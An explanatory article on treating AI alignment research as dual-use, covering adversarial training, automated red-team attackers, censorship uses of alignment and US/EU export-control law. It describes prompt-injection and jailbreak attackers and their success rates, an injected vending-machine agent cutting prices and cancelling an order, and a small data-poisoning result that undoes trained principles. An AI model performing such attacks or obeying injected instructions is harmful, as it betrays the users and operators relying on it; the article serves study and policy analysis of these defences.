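# Treating AI alignment research as dual-use: adversarial training, stress-testing, and the effects on publication and funding

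## What are adversarial training and distribution-shift red-teaming, and what does "dual-use" mean?

AI alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Some of it tries to make systems fail. In red-teaming, researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. In adversarial training, they train the model on such attacks so that it learns to withstand them. In distribution-shift red-teaming, they change the conditions around a model to find where its good behaviour breaks down. All of this produces working attacks and detailed knowledge of weak points, which raises the question of whether governments, publishers and funders should treat it as "dual-use". That label is used in export law for some encryption products and in science policy for some virus experiments.

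OpenAI faced a version of the question in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that the company trained to break other language models. It specialises in prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into material that a model reads (a web page, an e-mail, a file) so that the model obeys the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and rewarded it when an injection worked. The company also trained a group of defender models alongside the attacker, rewarding them for resisting injections and finishing their original task, so the attacker had to keep finding new attacks. OpenAI then used the resulting attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. In its announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI reported that the attacker beat the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, against 13% for human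 red-teamers.

OpenAI released the project's hardened model and published the training method with a selection of sample attacks, but kept the attacker in-house to keep its malicious abilities from people who would use them. By contrast, a group at Pennsylvania State University put its attacker's code online in August. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this automatic prompt-injection attacker, which can apply its stored strategies to previously unseen models and needs only about ten queries per case. Both teams said that one purpose of the work was to improve defences.

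### Adversarial training

Adversarial training predates chatbots and comes from image recognition. An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks identical to a person, because someone has changed each pixel slightly to cause an error. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes this weakness to the way many changes, each too small to notice, add up.

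A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a class according to whether the total is positive or negative. The margin is the distance by which the total falls on the correct side of zero. Suppose the margin is 0.6, and an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.1. The attacker does best by pushing each feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by 0.1 times the absolute value of that weight. If the absolute values of all the weights sum to 8, the margin falls by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, to −0.2, and the classification flips. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. To make this input safe while keeping the margin at 0.6, training would have to bring the sum of the absolute values below 6.

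Real classifiers fail in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues took a simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence its standard formula:

**min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]**

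Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's adjustable numbers, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, δ is one such change, and E is the average over the data. The inner part of the formula gives, for each input, the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the model to minimize the average of those worst losses. In practice, the two steps alternate throughout training.

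The inner step matters most for the dual-use question because it is, as Mądry and colleagues write, "precisely the problem of attacking a given neural network". A team has to build the attack before it can build the defence, and a weak attack gives a weak defence. The defence also protects only against changes in S. Their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, but the figure for small colour photographs was 46%. They released the code for the digit network and invited others to try to break the network.

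The idea has to be adapted for language models because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. One solution is to change the numbers into which the model converts the words, as *latent adversarial training* does by disturbing the model's internal representations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the formula for this method. The inner step looks for the disturbance, within a fixed size, that most raises the likelihood of a harmful answer relative to a harmless one, and the outer step trains the model to give the harmless answer anyway. The other solution, which GPT-Red uses, is to keep real text and have a second model write the attacks.

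Both still have an old limitation. Adversarial training protects mainly against the types of attack that a model met in training, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Wallace and colleagues similarly say they built GPT-Red because models trained on a small set of attacks learn those patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Developers therefore have reason to build attackers that are more varied and work on more targets. A deliberately weak attacker would probably not give them the full defensive benefit.

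### Testing under changed conditions

A model can also fail without an attacker when conditions differ from those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. Average accuracy can hide this problem. A model that is right 98% of the time on nine-tenths of its cases and 60% of the time on the harder remaining tenth has an overall accuracy of 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2%. If the same model is then used where the harder cases make up half of the total, its accuracy drops to 79%.

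Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the remedy in a form close to the one for adversarial training:

**min over θ of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q L(θ, x, y) ]**

The opponent now picks a whole set of conditions, Q, from a list 𝒬 of those that might arise, and E_Q is the average loss under Q. When 𝒬 consists of every possible mixture of known groups, the worst mixture is always the single worst group, so the formula reduces to improving performance on that group. Red-teaming for distribution shift, or stress-testing, is only the inner search, in which the tester keeps the model fixed and looks for the Q that makes it fail. The outer step is training the model against what the tester finds.

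Their bird classifier, which had to separate waterbirds from landbirds, resembled the invented example above. Most waterbirds in its training photographs appeared in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed a waterbird on land, so the model learned to rely on the background. Its average accuracy on new pictures was 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. Training for the worst group was not enough by itself to fix this kind of fault. On a second task, judging hair colour in portraits, that training left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%, which rose to 86.7% when the team also stopped the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

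The two formulas can also be combined. The method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) generates attacks on a language model, then gives more weight in training to the most damaging ones. This prepares the model for a worse mix of attacks than the one in the data. On one small open model, Mistral-7B, it cut the average success rate of attacks from about 44% to 21%. The training can also go too far, as when a variant cut the success rate on another model, Llama-3-8B, to zero but the model's score on harmless requests fell to 65%.

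Testers of language models seldom have a list of groups to check and have to guess which changes will matter. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote inputs without changing their meaning and tested eight models on them. Once the models could work with the altered text, they often stayed about as useful as before, while their alignment failures rose more sharply. A more familiar shift is from conversation to action. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that alignment training still consists largely of short questions and answers, whereas deployed agents use tools over many steps.

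The conditions tested can include a model's later training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on many documents describing a charter of principles for a fictional shipping trade. They then trained it on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later favoured different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team repeated the process with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) altered to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The two versions looked alike in ordinary chat tests. The result is a warning to developers who rely on the technique, but it also shows how little data is needed to undo it.

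### Three meanings of "dual-use"

In export law, "dual-use" describes items with both civilian and military uses. The European Union's definition, quoted in *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), covers goods, software and technology.

A control list is a government's catalogue of sensitive items, usually described by technical specifications, and a licence is the permission an exporter needs before sending a listed item abroad. As Kolja Brockmann explains in a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the lists cover software and "technology" as well as hardware, with "technology" meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Catch-all controls extend to unlisted items bound for certain weapons programmes or embargoed armies. Basic scientific research and information already in the public domain are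 generally exempt. If a laboratory in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, US law treats this as an export, known as a deemed export.

In life-science policy, "dual-use" describes research that serves a good purpose but could also do serious harm if misused, whether by an army or by anyone else. An experiment on how a virus spreads, for example, might help someone design a vaccine or start an epidemic. Kaffee and colleagues apply this meaning to language technology, defining dual use as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. Their definition excludes unintended side effects, such as gender bias in machine translation. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, apply a similar idea to alignment, arguing that the training that stops a model from explaining bombs can equally stop it from discussing politics.

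In the AI safety debate, "dual-use" also has a third meaning, in which the two "uses" are safety and capability, or what a model can do. *Some background for reasoning about dual use alignment*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, separates this meaning from the ordinary one. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers worked on the method to get human preferences into AI systems, and it also proved valuable to companies selling them. The worry is that, even if nobody is malicious, more powerful systems will arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Safety and capability are also hard to measure separately, because scores on some safety benchmarks rise with general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that researchers who propose new safety tests report how closely the scores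 track capability.

Work can be dual-use under one of these meanings and not under another. GPT-Red can clearly be used for both benefit and harm, which is the reason OpenAI gives for keeping it in-house. It less clearly advances capability, since OpenAI found that the training did not affect GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities, though an agent that resists hijacking is certainly easier to sell. Its status under export law would depend on the wording of a control list or on its destination, and a dangerous tool that no entry describes may not need a licence.

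The bird classifier is almost the opposite case. The paper has no obvious malicious use, but a method that raises accuracy on rare cases improves both capability and safety, and an army would have reason to want a system that recognises objects against unfamiliar backgrounds.

Critics of the term "dual-use" object that it is too easy to apply. In *Google "Toaster Laser"*, a set of letters that *Issues in Science and Technology* printed in 2025, a law lecturer observes that even a toaster can have a military application. If every technology qualifies, the label doesn't distinguish one from another. The malicious-use meaning has the same problem. When Kaffee and colleagues showed a draft definition to people working in language technology, 56% of the 48 who completed the survey agreed with it, but a majority found it too vague.

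One reply is to treat dual use as a matter of degree. The LessWrong post *Dual-useness is a ratio* proposes weighing how much a technique improves the chance of safe AI against how much it speeds up AI. This makes sense for a researcher choosing between projects. It is less useful to an official who must decide whether to require a licence, and the post offers no unit for either side of the ratio. The letter-writer would drop the term "dual use" and have people state who is at risk, from what, and how the harm would happen. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes a similar, modest proposal that technical alignment papers should routinely include a short assessment of whether the technique makes dangerous misuse more likely.

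Export law handles this problem by keeping the definition broad and using a control list to specify which items are covered. An entry can set a performance threshold, and it covers software or information only if the connection to the listed item is close enough. The objection is therefore stronger against a general label than against a narrow entry. A rule covering all "adversarial training" would catch a formula that has been public since 2017, along with thousands of harmless image classifiers. A rule limited to trained attackers that succeed against AI systems now in service would catch far less, but someone would have to define the threshold for success.

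## How can methods built for safety be turned to other ends?

Safety methods can serve other ends in four main ways. Someone can use an attacker built for adversarial training to carry out real attacks. Armies and police forces can use hardening methods to protect their own systems from interference. Governments and companies can use alignment training to control what people find out. Work meant to make AI safe can also make it more capable or easier to sell.

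### The attacker inside the defence

Adversarial training has one part that finds attacks and another that trains a model to resist them, and the first part works without the second. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA built only an attacker. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, goals in ordinary language, such as getting another model to write malware, and rewarded it when the other model's answer met the goal. Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on new goals. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because the team scored them differently. Qwen3-8B's earlier, ordinary safety training didn't stop it from becoming an effective attacker. The team left testing whether its attacks would help to train a defence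 for later work.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One describe a system that learns which combinations of known requests and tactics work against a particular target. They tested it on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. The system eventually got harmful answers to all of them from Mistral-7B and to 93.4% of them from Llama-3-70B, both older open models. The best earlier method in their comparison managed 97.6% and 67.2%.

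However, the system could try up to 150 times per request, so even a weak attack could succeed through repetition. If each try independently has a 3% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 150 is 1 − 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 99%. The success rates for single attempts are more informative. When the team trained the system against Mistral-7B and then used it on Llama-3-70B without further training, 25% of its attempts worked, compared with 9% for random combinations and 45% for a version trained on Llama-3-70B itself. Some of what the system learned about Mistral-7B therefore carried over to Llama-3-70B.

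Newer commercial models are much harder to break. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran the open-source red-teaming toolkit HackAgent against three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. For the two kinds of attack used on all three models, the success rate was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, although the attacks on Fable 5.1 also used a newer attacker model. Disguising requests in fixed ways that don't change after a refusal worked less than 0.2% of the time on the two models where it was tried. The toolkit still produced hundreds of harmful answers from each model without a human expert.

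Teams that build such systems have reached different conclusions about releasing them. OpenAI kept GPT-Red in-house. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming methods "inherently have dual use risks" but think that, on balance, access to the tools helps developers. Zymet and colleagues want people who adapt their system to share attack data only with verified safety researchers, and to check that anyone who receives the trained weights belongs to a recognised institution. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) released both its defence and the tools for attacking it, on the grounds that these gave bad actors little beyond what was already public.

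Building a weaker attacker would lower the risk, but would probably also weaken the defence. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained the same defender against attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The defender became more robust when it trained against the larger attacker.

The main doubt is how much a specialised attacker adds to what people can already do. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) reports that ordinary reasoning models could plan and carry out jailbreaks on other models, sometimes including models of their own generation. In the test where GPT-Red beat the human red-teamers, Wallace and colleagues also found that plain GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to produce a single attack, and did considerably better once it could practise on the target.

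Attacks also become less useful when the target changes. An early version of Wallace and colleagues' system found attacks against one model, but these did not always work when replayed against eight others. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, now fails on only 0.05% of those placed directly in a user's message.

These points weaken the case for worrying about a list of old attacks, but they matter less for the attacking model, which can adapt. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, along with a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

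A specialised attacker probably adds most against well-defended targets. In ten data-theft tests against an OpenAI coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tests but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red broke harder ones. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) suggests the same. It reports that hand-crafted attacks on browser agents failed in all 140 trials, but warns that a fully trained attacker remains the most plausible way to get through. A thief who stole GPT-Red would therefore gain little against a weak chatbot that ordinary models can already break, but possibly quite a lot against a company's best agent.

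### Robustness for whoever owns the system

A defence against manipulation protects whatever system it goes into, including a weapon. Matt Turek is an official at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), he gives the example of a sticker that makes a recognition system mistake a tank for a school bus. A civilian researcher who stops stickers from confusing a self-driving car may also help an army identify tanks.

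The same reasoning applies to surveillance, though with less evidence. When Intel announced it was joining a DARPA programme on these attacks, it published a photograph of staff using a specially designed T-shirt to confuse an AI system. A protester might want a shirt like that to avoid cameras that track people, and a more robust camera system would make the shirt useless.

The Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme looked for defences against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one team in a four-year, multimillion-dollar project. The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, when it planned to wind the programme down.

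GARD's researchers, from IBM, Google, the University of Chicago and elsewhere, put much of their work online. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a testbed for trying defences against known attacks, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox software library, and a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors. Google added some deliberately broken defences for people to practise on. DARPA (2021) explained this openness by comparing the field to cryptography, where technology improves when people are free to try to break it, according to programme manager Bruce Draper. DARPA also gave GARD tools to the Pentagon's central AI office, which could adapt them for military use.

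A later programme, DARPA's SABER, is more secretive and focuses more on attack. DARPA's *SABER* page describes a plan to build a team that attacks military ground vehicles and drones that use AI, so that the armed forces know how vulnerable such systems are. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told bidders that the programme seeks to assess vulnerabilities and "is not interested in defense", although the attackers will give feedback to the defenders. When a bidder asked about ways to attack an adversary's AI-enabled drones, DARPA answered that this was "certainly within scope". Participants need DARPA's approval before they publish anything, and those who attend the field tests need a security clearance. US Cyber Command is among the agencies due to receive the results.

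Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a SABER contract worth $3.9 million, a modest sum by military standards. But DARPA's approach has changed considerably since 2021, when it put tools for testing attacks and defences online for anyone to use. By 2025 it was paying for attacks on battlefield systems and reviewing what researchers could publish about them.

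None of this shows that alignment research on language models helps armies much. SABER excludes language models and concentrates on the smaller recognition systems that a drone might carry. DARPA, when asked whether experience of red-teaming language models would count, said only that some of it could probably transfer. The agency also says nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the military value of defending against them is uncertain too. Almost anything that makes software more dependable will help an army that uses software. This benefit to armies is a reason to watch particular military projects, but a weak reason to restrict a general method that self-driving cars also need.

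### Alignment as control of information

Ball and Hackemann focus on the threat from people who already control a model, rather than from outsiders who steal an attacker. They presented their position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July. Alignment researchers usually say they want AI to follow human intentions and values, but their methods work with whatever values the person in charge picks. That person can use them for censorship, by making a model withhold information, or for manipulation, by making it distort information without users noticing.

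All alignment suppresses or changes some answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safety work. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. The second test is rather broad, and might well cover a company that quietly told its chatbot to favour the company's own products.

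The paper then goes through the three stages at which developers shape a model:

| Stage | How it can control information | What it takes | How lasting it is | Reported example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data before training | Removes material so that the model never learns it | Control of the whole training process, very large computing resources | Fundamental | Chinese companies remove text on politically sensitive subjects |
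| Alignment training afterwards | Rewards preferred answers, or trains the model to follow written guidelines | The model's weights, moderate to high computing resources | Persistent, but people can train it away or get round it | China's internet regulator requires lists of questions that models must refuse |
| Control while the model is running | Adds hidden instructions, or a filter that blocks answers | Access to the running system, often very little computing | Superficial and quick to change | Elon Musk's company changes the instructions for its chatbot, Grok |

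The most detailed evidence comes from China. According to press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, the regulator has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

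The effects can also spread to other countries. Studies have found that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the training text available in that script, which Chinese government censorship has shaped for years.

Musk, Grok's private owner, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently because of new hidden instructions. After an update that included an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", Grok gave antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. The episode shows that an owner can easily change a model's politics but may predict the result poorly.

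Adversarial training can help a model resist jailbreaks, including those that people use to get past censorship. A government could probably use it to stop jailbreaks that get a model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view, which they do not share, that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get round internet blocks.

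Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They point out that poorly aligned chatbots have already featured in reported suicides, that criminals could exploit models without safeguards, and that the stakes will rise as AI acts more independently. They want developers to show their alignment policies and data at least to independent auditors. They also want tests for censorship and political bias that work without a developer's cooperation, since hostile governments and companies beyond the law's reach will not cooperate. Finally, they propose keeping many competing models available, teaching the public about the problem, and having researchers write more serious statements about how others could misuse their work.

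The cases are evidence that people use these methods for censorship, but not that alignment research made much difference. Keyword lists are old technology, and anyone who runs a chatbot can write hidden instructions for it. A government can also ban a model outright, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge when they consider the objection that they have exaggerated the risk. Research probably matters more for alignment training and for filters, where better methods let a censor block an idea instead of a list of words. Research would also matter if it produced refusals that users could no longer get round.

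### Safety work that raises capability

Some safety researchers believe that their field has already sped up AI development through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a separate model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the main model to give answers that the separate model scores highly. The training turns a language model that mostly continues whatever text it receives into one that behaves more like an assistant, which is what most customers want.

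Critics argue that by developing training from human feedback, safety researchers gave companies a way to turn an awkward technology into a product with little extra computing, leaving everyone less time to solve the harder safety problems. Their evidence comes from 2022, when OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al.) reported that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the human-feedback stage took less than 2% as much computing as the original training of GPT-3. Later that year OpenAI used a similar method to make ChatGPT, which brought the industry many more users and competitors and much more money.

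Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, replied to such criticism in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that training models to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that companies would have turned to human feedback anyway as it became more important to them. He thought that holding the method back might also have led people to underestimate what AI could do, which would have slowed progress at first but made later change more abrupt. He also thought researchers needed a basic working method before they could make much progress on harder alignment problems.

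The OpenAI experiments provide evidence for both sides. Models that only imitated human-written examples did better than GPT-3 but worse than models that also learned from human feedback, so imitation alone would have delivered part of the gain. The experiments also measured which answers people liked, not whether a model could do something new. But a model doesn't need new abilities to attract investment, and ChatGPT's success suggests that ease of use mattered a great deal. Human feedback probably did bring commercial chatbots forward, but no one can measure by how much.

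There is less reason to think that adversarial training makes models more capable. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the defenders' scores for factual knowledge, reasoning and following instructions stayed about the same. Adversarial training may have a larger commercial effect. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using a trained attacker to protect a browser agent that clicks and types for its user. OpenAI notes that such an agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more, so better protection should let the company give it more to do.

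Safety and capability work can also share materials. Wallace and colleagues made most of GPT-Red's training scenarios by converting existing tasks for training ordinary abilities. This saved effort and made the safety work more realistic, but it would also make it hard for an official to distinguish safety work from capability work.

### What each artefact can be used for

A research project produces several artefacts, and a rule could treat each one differently. The trained attacker model most directly helps someone who wants to attack a system, while the general idea behind the research is most useful to people who want to protect or control their own system.

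| Artefact | Attacking other people's systems | Protecting weapons or surveillance | Controlling information | Raising capability or sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Little, since the basic idea is long public | Yes, for any owner with the skill to apply it | Yes, since it works for any kind of refusal | Possibly, as with human feedback |
| Algorithm | Some, for people with a model and computing power | Yes | Yes, especially for alignment training and filters | Possibly, as with human feedback |
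| Code | Yes, because it saves time and skill | Yes, as with GARD's public tools | Some, if the censor trains its own model | Some, by saving developers work |
| Attack examples | Yes, until developers fix the weakness | Some, as test and training data for similar systems | Both ways: they help users past a censor and help the censor to block them | Little |
| Trained attacker | Yes, and probably most against well-defended targets | Some, as a tester, if it suits the type of system | Some, for finding and closing ways round a censor | Little directly, though it helps to make agents safe enough to sell |
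| Hardened model | Little | Yes, if the owner builds it into such a system | Yes, if the owner chooses what it refuses | Little change in ability, but easier to sell |

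## Do export-control rules already cover this research?

Export-control rules mostly do not cover this research, provided the researchers publish it. The law applies to each artefact separately, so a university may be free to post a paper but need a licence to share the model behind it. The exporter has to work out whether an item counts as software or technology, whether a control list describes it, how closely it is linked to a listed item, and whether it is public or basic research. Even an unlisted item may need a licence because of who will use it and for what.

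A hypothetical project can serve as a test case. A professor at a US university, an American postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student from Brazil build a prompt-injection attacker from an open model with 8 billion parameters. They want to learn how to make AI office assistants resist such attacks. A company funds the work under a contract that lets it veto any publication. The team produces a paper, its code, a collection of attack examples and the trained attacker.

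### Is the item on a list?

Under export law, the code is software and the paper is technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty states agree on common control lists, defines technology to include plans, formulae, models and manuals, as well as help such as training people. SIPRI's background paper concludes that this definition could conceivably include algorithms, training data and fully trained models.

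The trained attacker is harder to classify because its weights are a long table of numbers, neither a program nor a document. The United States once had an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The classification matters because the US rule on deemed exports covers technology and source code, but not a finished program in machine-readable form. If weights are technology, giving the Brazilian student a copy can count as an export to Brazil.

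That entry no longer exists. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and it came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs dual-use export controls within the Commerce Department, formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that it "has never been enforced". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the weights entry among the parts that the bureau removed. The new controls in the November rule concern chips, including those in foreign data centres that companies based in China use remotely.

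The university's attacker would have fallen outside the weights entry anyway. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. If the open model's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The team's own training would add little. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker, which started from a model of the same size, would also have fallen outside the entry. A computing threshold covers only the largest general models, and a small model far below it can still be a good attacker.

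No control list is known to name alignment research, adversarial training or the red-teaming of AI models. The nearest US and European entries cover software for creating or controlling programs that get past a computer's defences. The drafters had in mind code that breaks into a device, not a sentence in an e-mail that persuades an AI assistant to misbehave, so the university's attacker probably falls outside these entries. An attacker whose injections made an agent install hostile code would be a less clear case.

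### How close must the link to a listed item be?

Software that isn't itself listed can still need a licence if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology can need one if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance or functions that put the item on the list. Wassenaar's definition of "required" covers only the portion of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for that performance or those functions.

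General AI methods usually fail the "required" test. According to SIPRI, basic machine-learning algorithms have too broad a range of uses to pass it in most cases, even if the finished model were export-controlled. Suppose a missile's guidance system is on a control list because it can recognise targets by itself, and its engineers use adversarial training to stop camouflage patterns from fooling it. The min-max formula helps them, but it would help the makers of a self-driving car just as much, so it isn't peculiarly responsible for anything the missile does.

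This defence weakens as the work gets closer to a particular weapon. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann suggests looking for signs of a specific purpose at each stage of a system's development. Raw photographs show little about purpose. Photographs selected and labelled to train a model to spot tanks under netting indicate a purpose, and the finished weights indicate it more strongly. Arms producers often label their own data or commission private datasets, which makes their models easier to classify.

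The test works less well for general products. An off-the-shelf vision model may end up in a weapon even though nobody designed it for that use, and SIPRI accepts that governments could not control every such model without seriously disrupting trade and AI development. Governments also differ in how strictly they read "specially designed". A hardening method could therefore be very useful to an army and still not need a licence.

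The university team passes the test easily because no control list covers the office assistants that its attacker targets. That might change if the sponsor were paying for attacks on a military drone, as DARPA does in SABER. The code and the attacker could then count as specially designed for a military item, and the stricter US rules on military technology might apply.

### Publication, and the trap in US law

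The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on dual-use items, do not cover information or software that has been published, except for some encryption software. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that "published" means publicly available without restrictions on sharing it further. A paper on an open website meets that standard, as does code that anyone may download and share, but a model that a team gives only to researchers whose identity it has checked does not.

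Ongoing university research is not yet published, so the regulations also exclude fundamental research. This is research whose results people in the field ordinarily publish, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. If the team were free to publish everything, the Brazilian student could read the code and study the attacks from the first day, even if the subject were on a control list.

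The sponsor's veto removes that protection, because results that the team can't publish without permission no longer count as intended for publication. If the results include controlled technology or source code, showing that material to the student becomes a deemed export. The regulations allow a brief review in which a sponsor checks only that a paper won't compromise a patent or disclose confidential information the sponsor supplied, but a right to block publication for any reason goes well beyond that. Government funding can create the same problem, since SABER's participants need DARPA's approval before they publish.

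Researchers can also lose the exclusion without any sponsor. Under the regulations, a result becomes subject to control once a researcher or institution decides to keep it restricted. Safety researchers do this when they publish a paper but withhold the attacker because it is dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Withholding it should reduce misuse, but the withheld material doesn't qualify as published. A team that releases everything online therefore has fewer export-control concerns than one that withholds dangerous material.

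An item that loses the exclusion becomes subject to the regulations, but that doesn't put it on the control list. Unlisted items fall into a residual category called EAR99, which usually needs a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations or prohibited end uses. The university's attacker probably belongs there, so the student could work on it despite the veto. That could change if the government later created an entry for trained attackers. This team might then have to apply for a licence or take the student off the project, while a team that was free to publish could carry on as before.

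### When an unlisted item still needs a licence

Catch-all controls depend on who will receive an item and how they intend to use it. The United States goes further than the international standards with its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive even ordinary unlisted items. If the professor e-mailed the unpublished attacker to a laboratory on that list, the university could be breaking the law. The regulations would not have covered the same file if the team had already posted it publicly.

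A government can also act against a single developer. In June 2026, a red-teaming result led the US government to impose export controls on two Anthropic models.

Enforcement is difficult because most of these transfers, such as a researcher copying a file to a shared folder, leave no trace at a border. SIPRI notes that authorities have to rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics, and that some researchers may not realise they are exporters. The invented project would probably be classified under US law as follows.

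| Artefact | Legal type | Relevant list entry | While the sponsor can block publication | After unrestricted release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Technology | None known | Subject to the regulations, but the student probably needs no licence to read it | Outside the regulations |
| Code | Software | None known, unless it also works as a conventional hacking tool | The same, as long as no entry describes it | Outside the regulations |
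| Attack examples | Probably technology | Usually none, but a target model's answers may contain listed information | The student may need a licence to see those answers | Outside, apart from anything the team holds back |
| Trained attacker | Probably technology | None since the weights entry went, and this model was too small for it | Subject to the regulations, but the student probably needs no licence to use it | Outside if anyone may download it and pass it on |

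### The European Union and Britain

The EU and Britain control much the same items as the United States, since both take most of their lists from Wassenaar and similar agreements. They also exempt public information and basic research, but they define the research exemption differently. The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation defines "basic scientific research" as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, and not primarily for a specific practical aim, and British law uses essentially the same definition. The American exemption depends on freedom to publish, so it can cover quite applied work at a US university. A team in Munich or Manchester building a tool to harden AI office assistants would have more trouble arguing that this was basic research, and its code wouldn't count as public until the team had released it.

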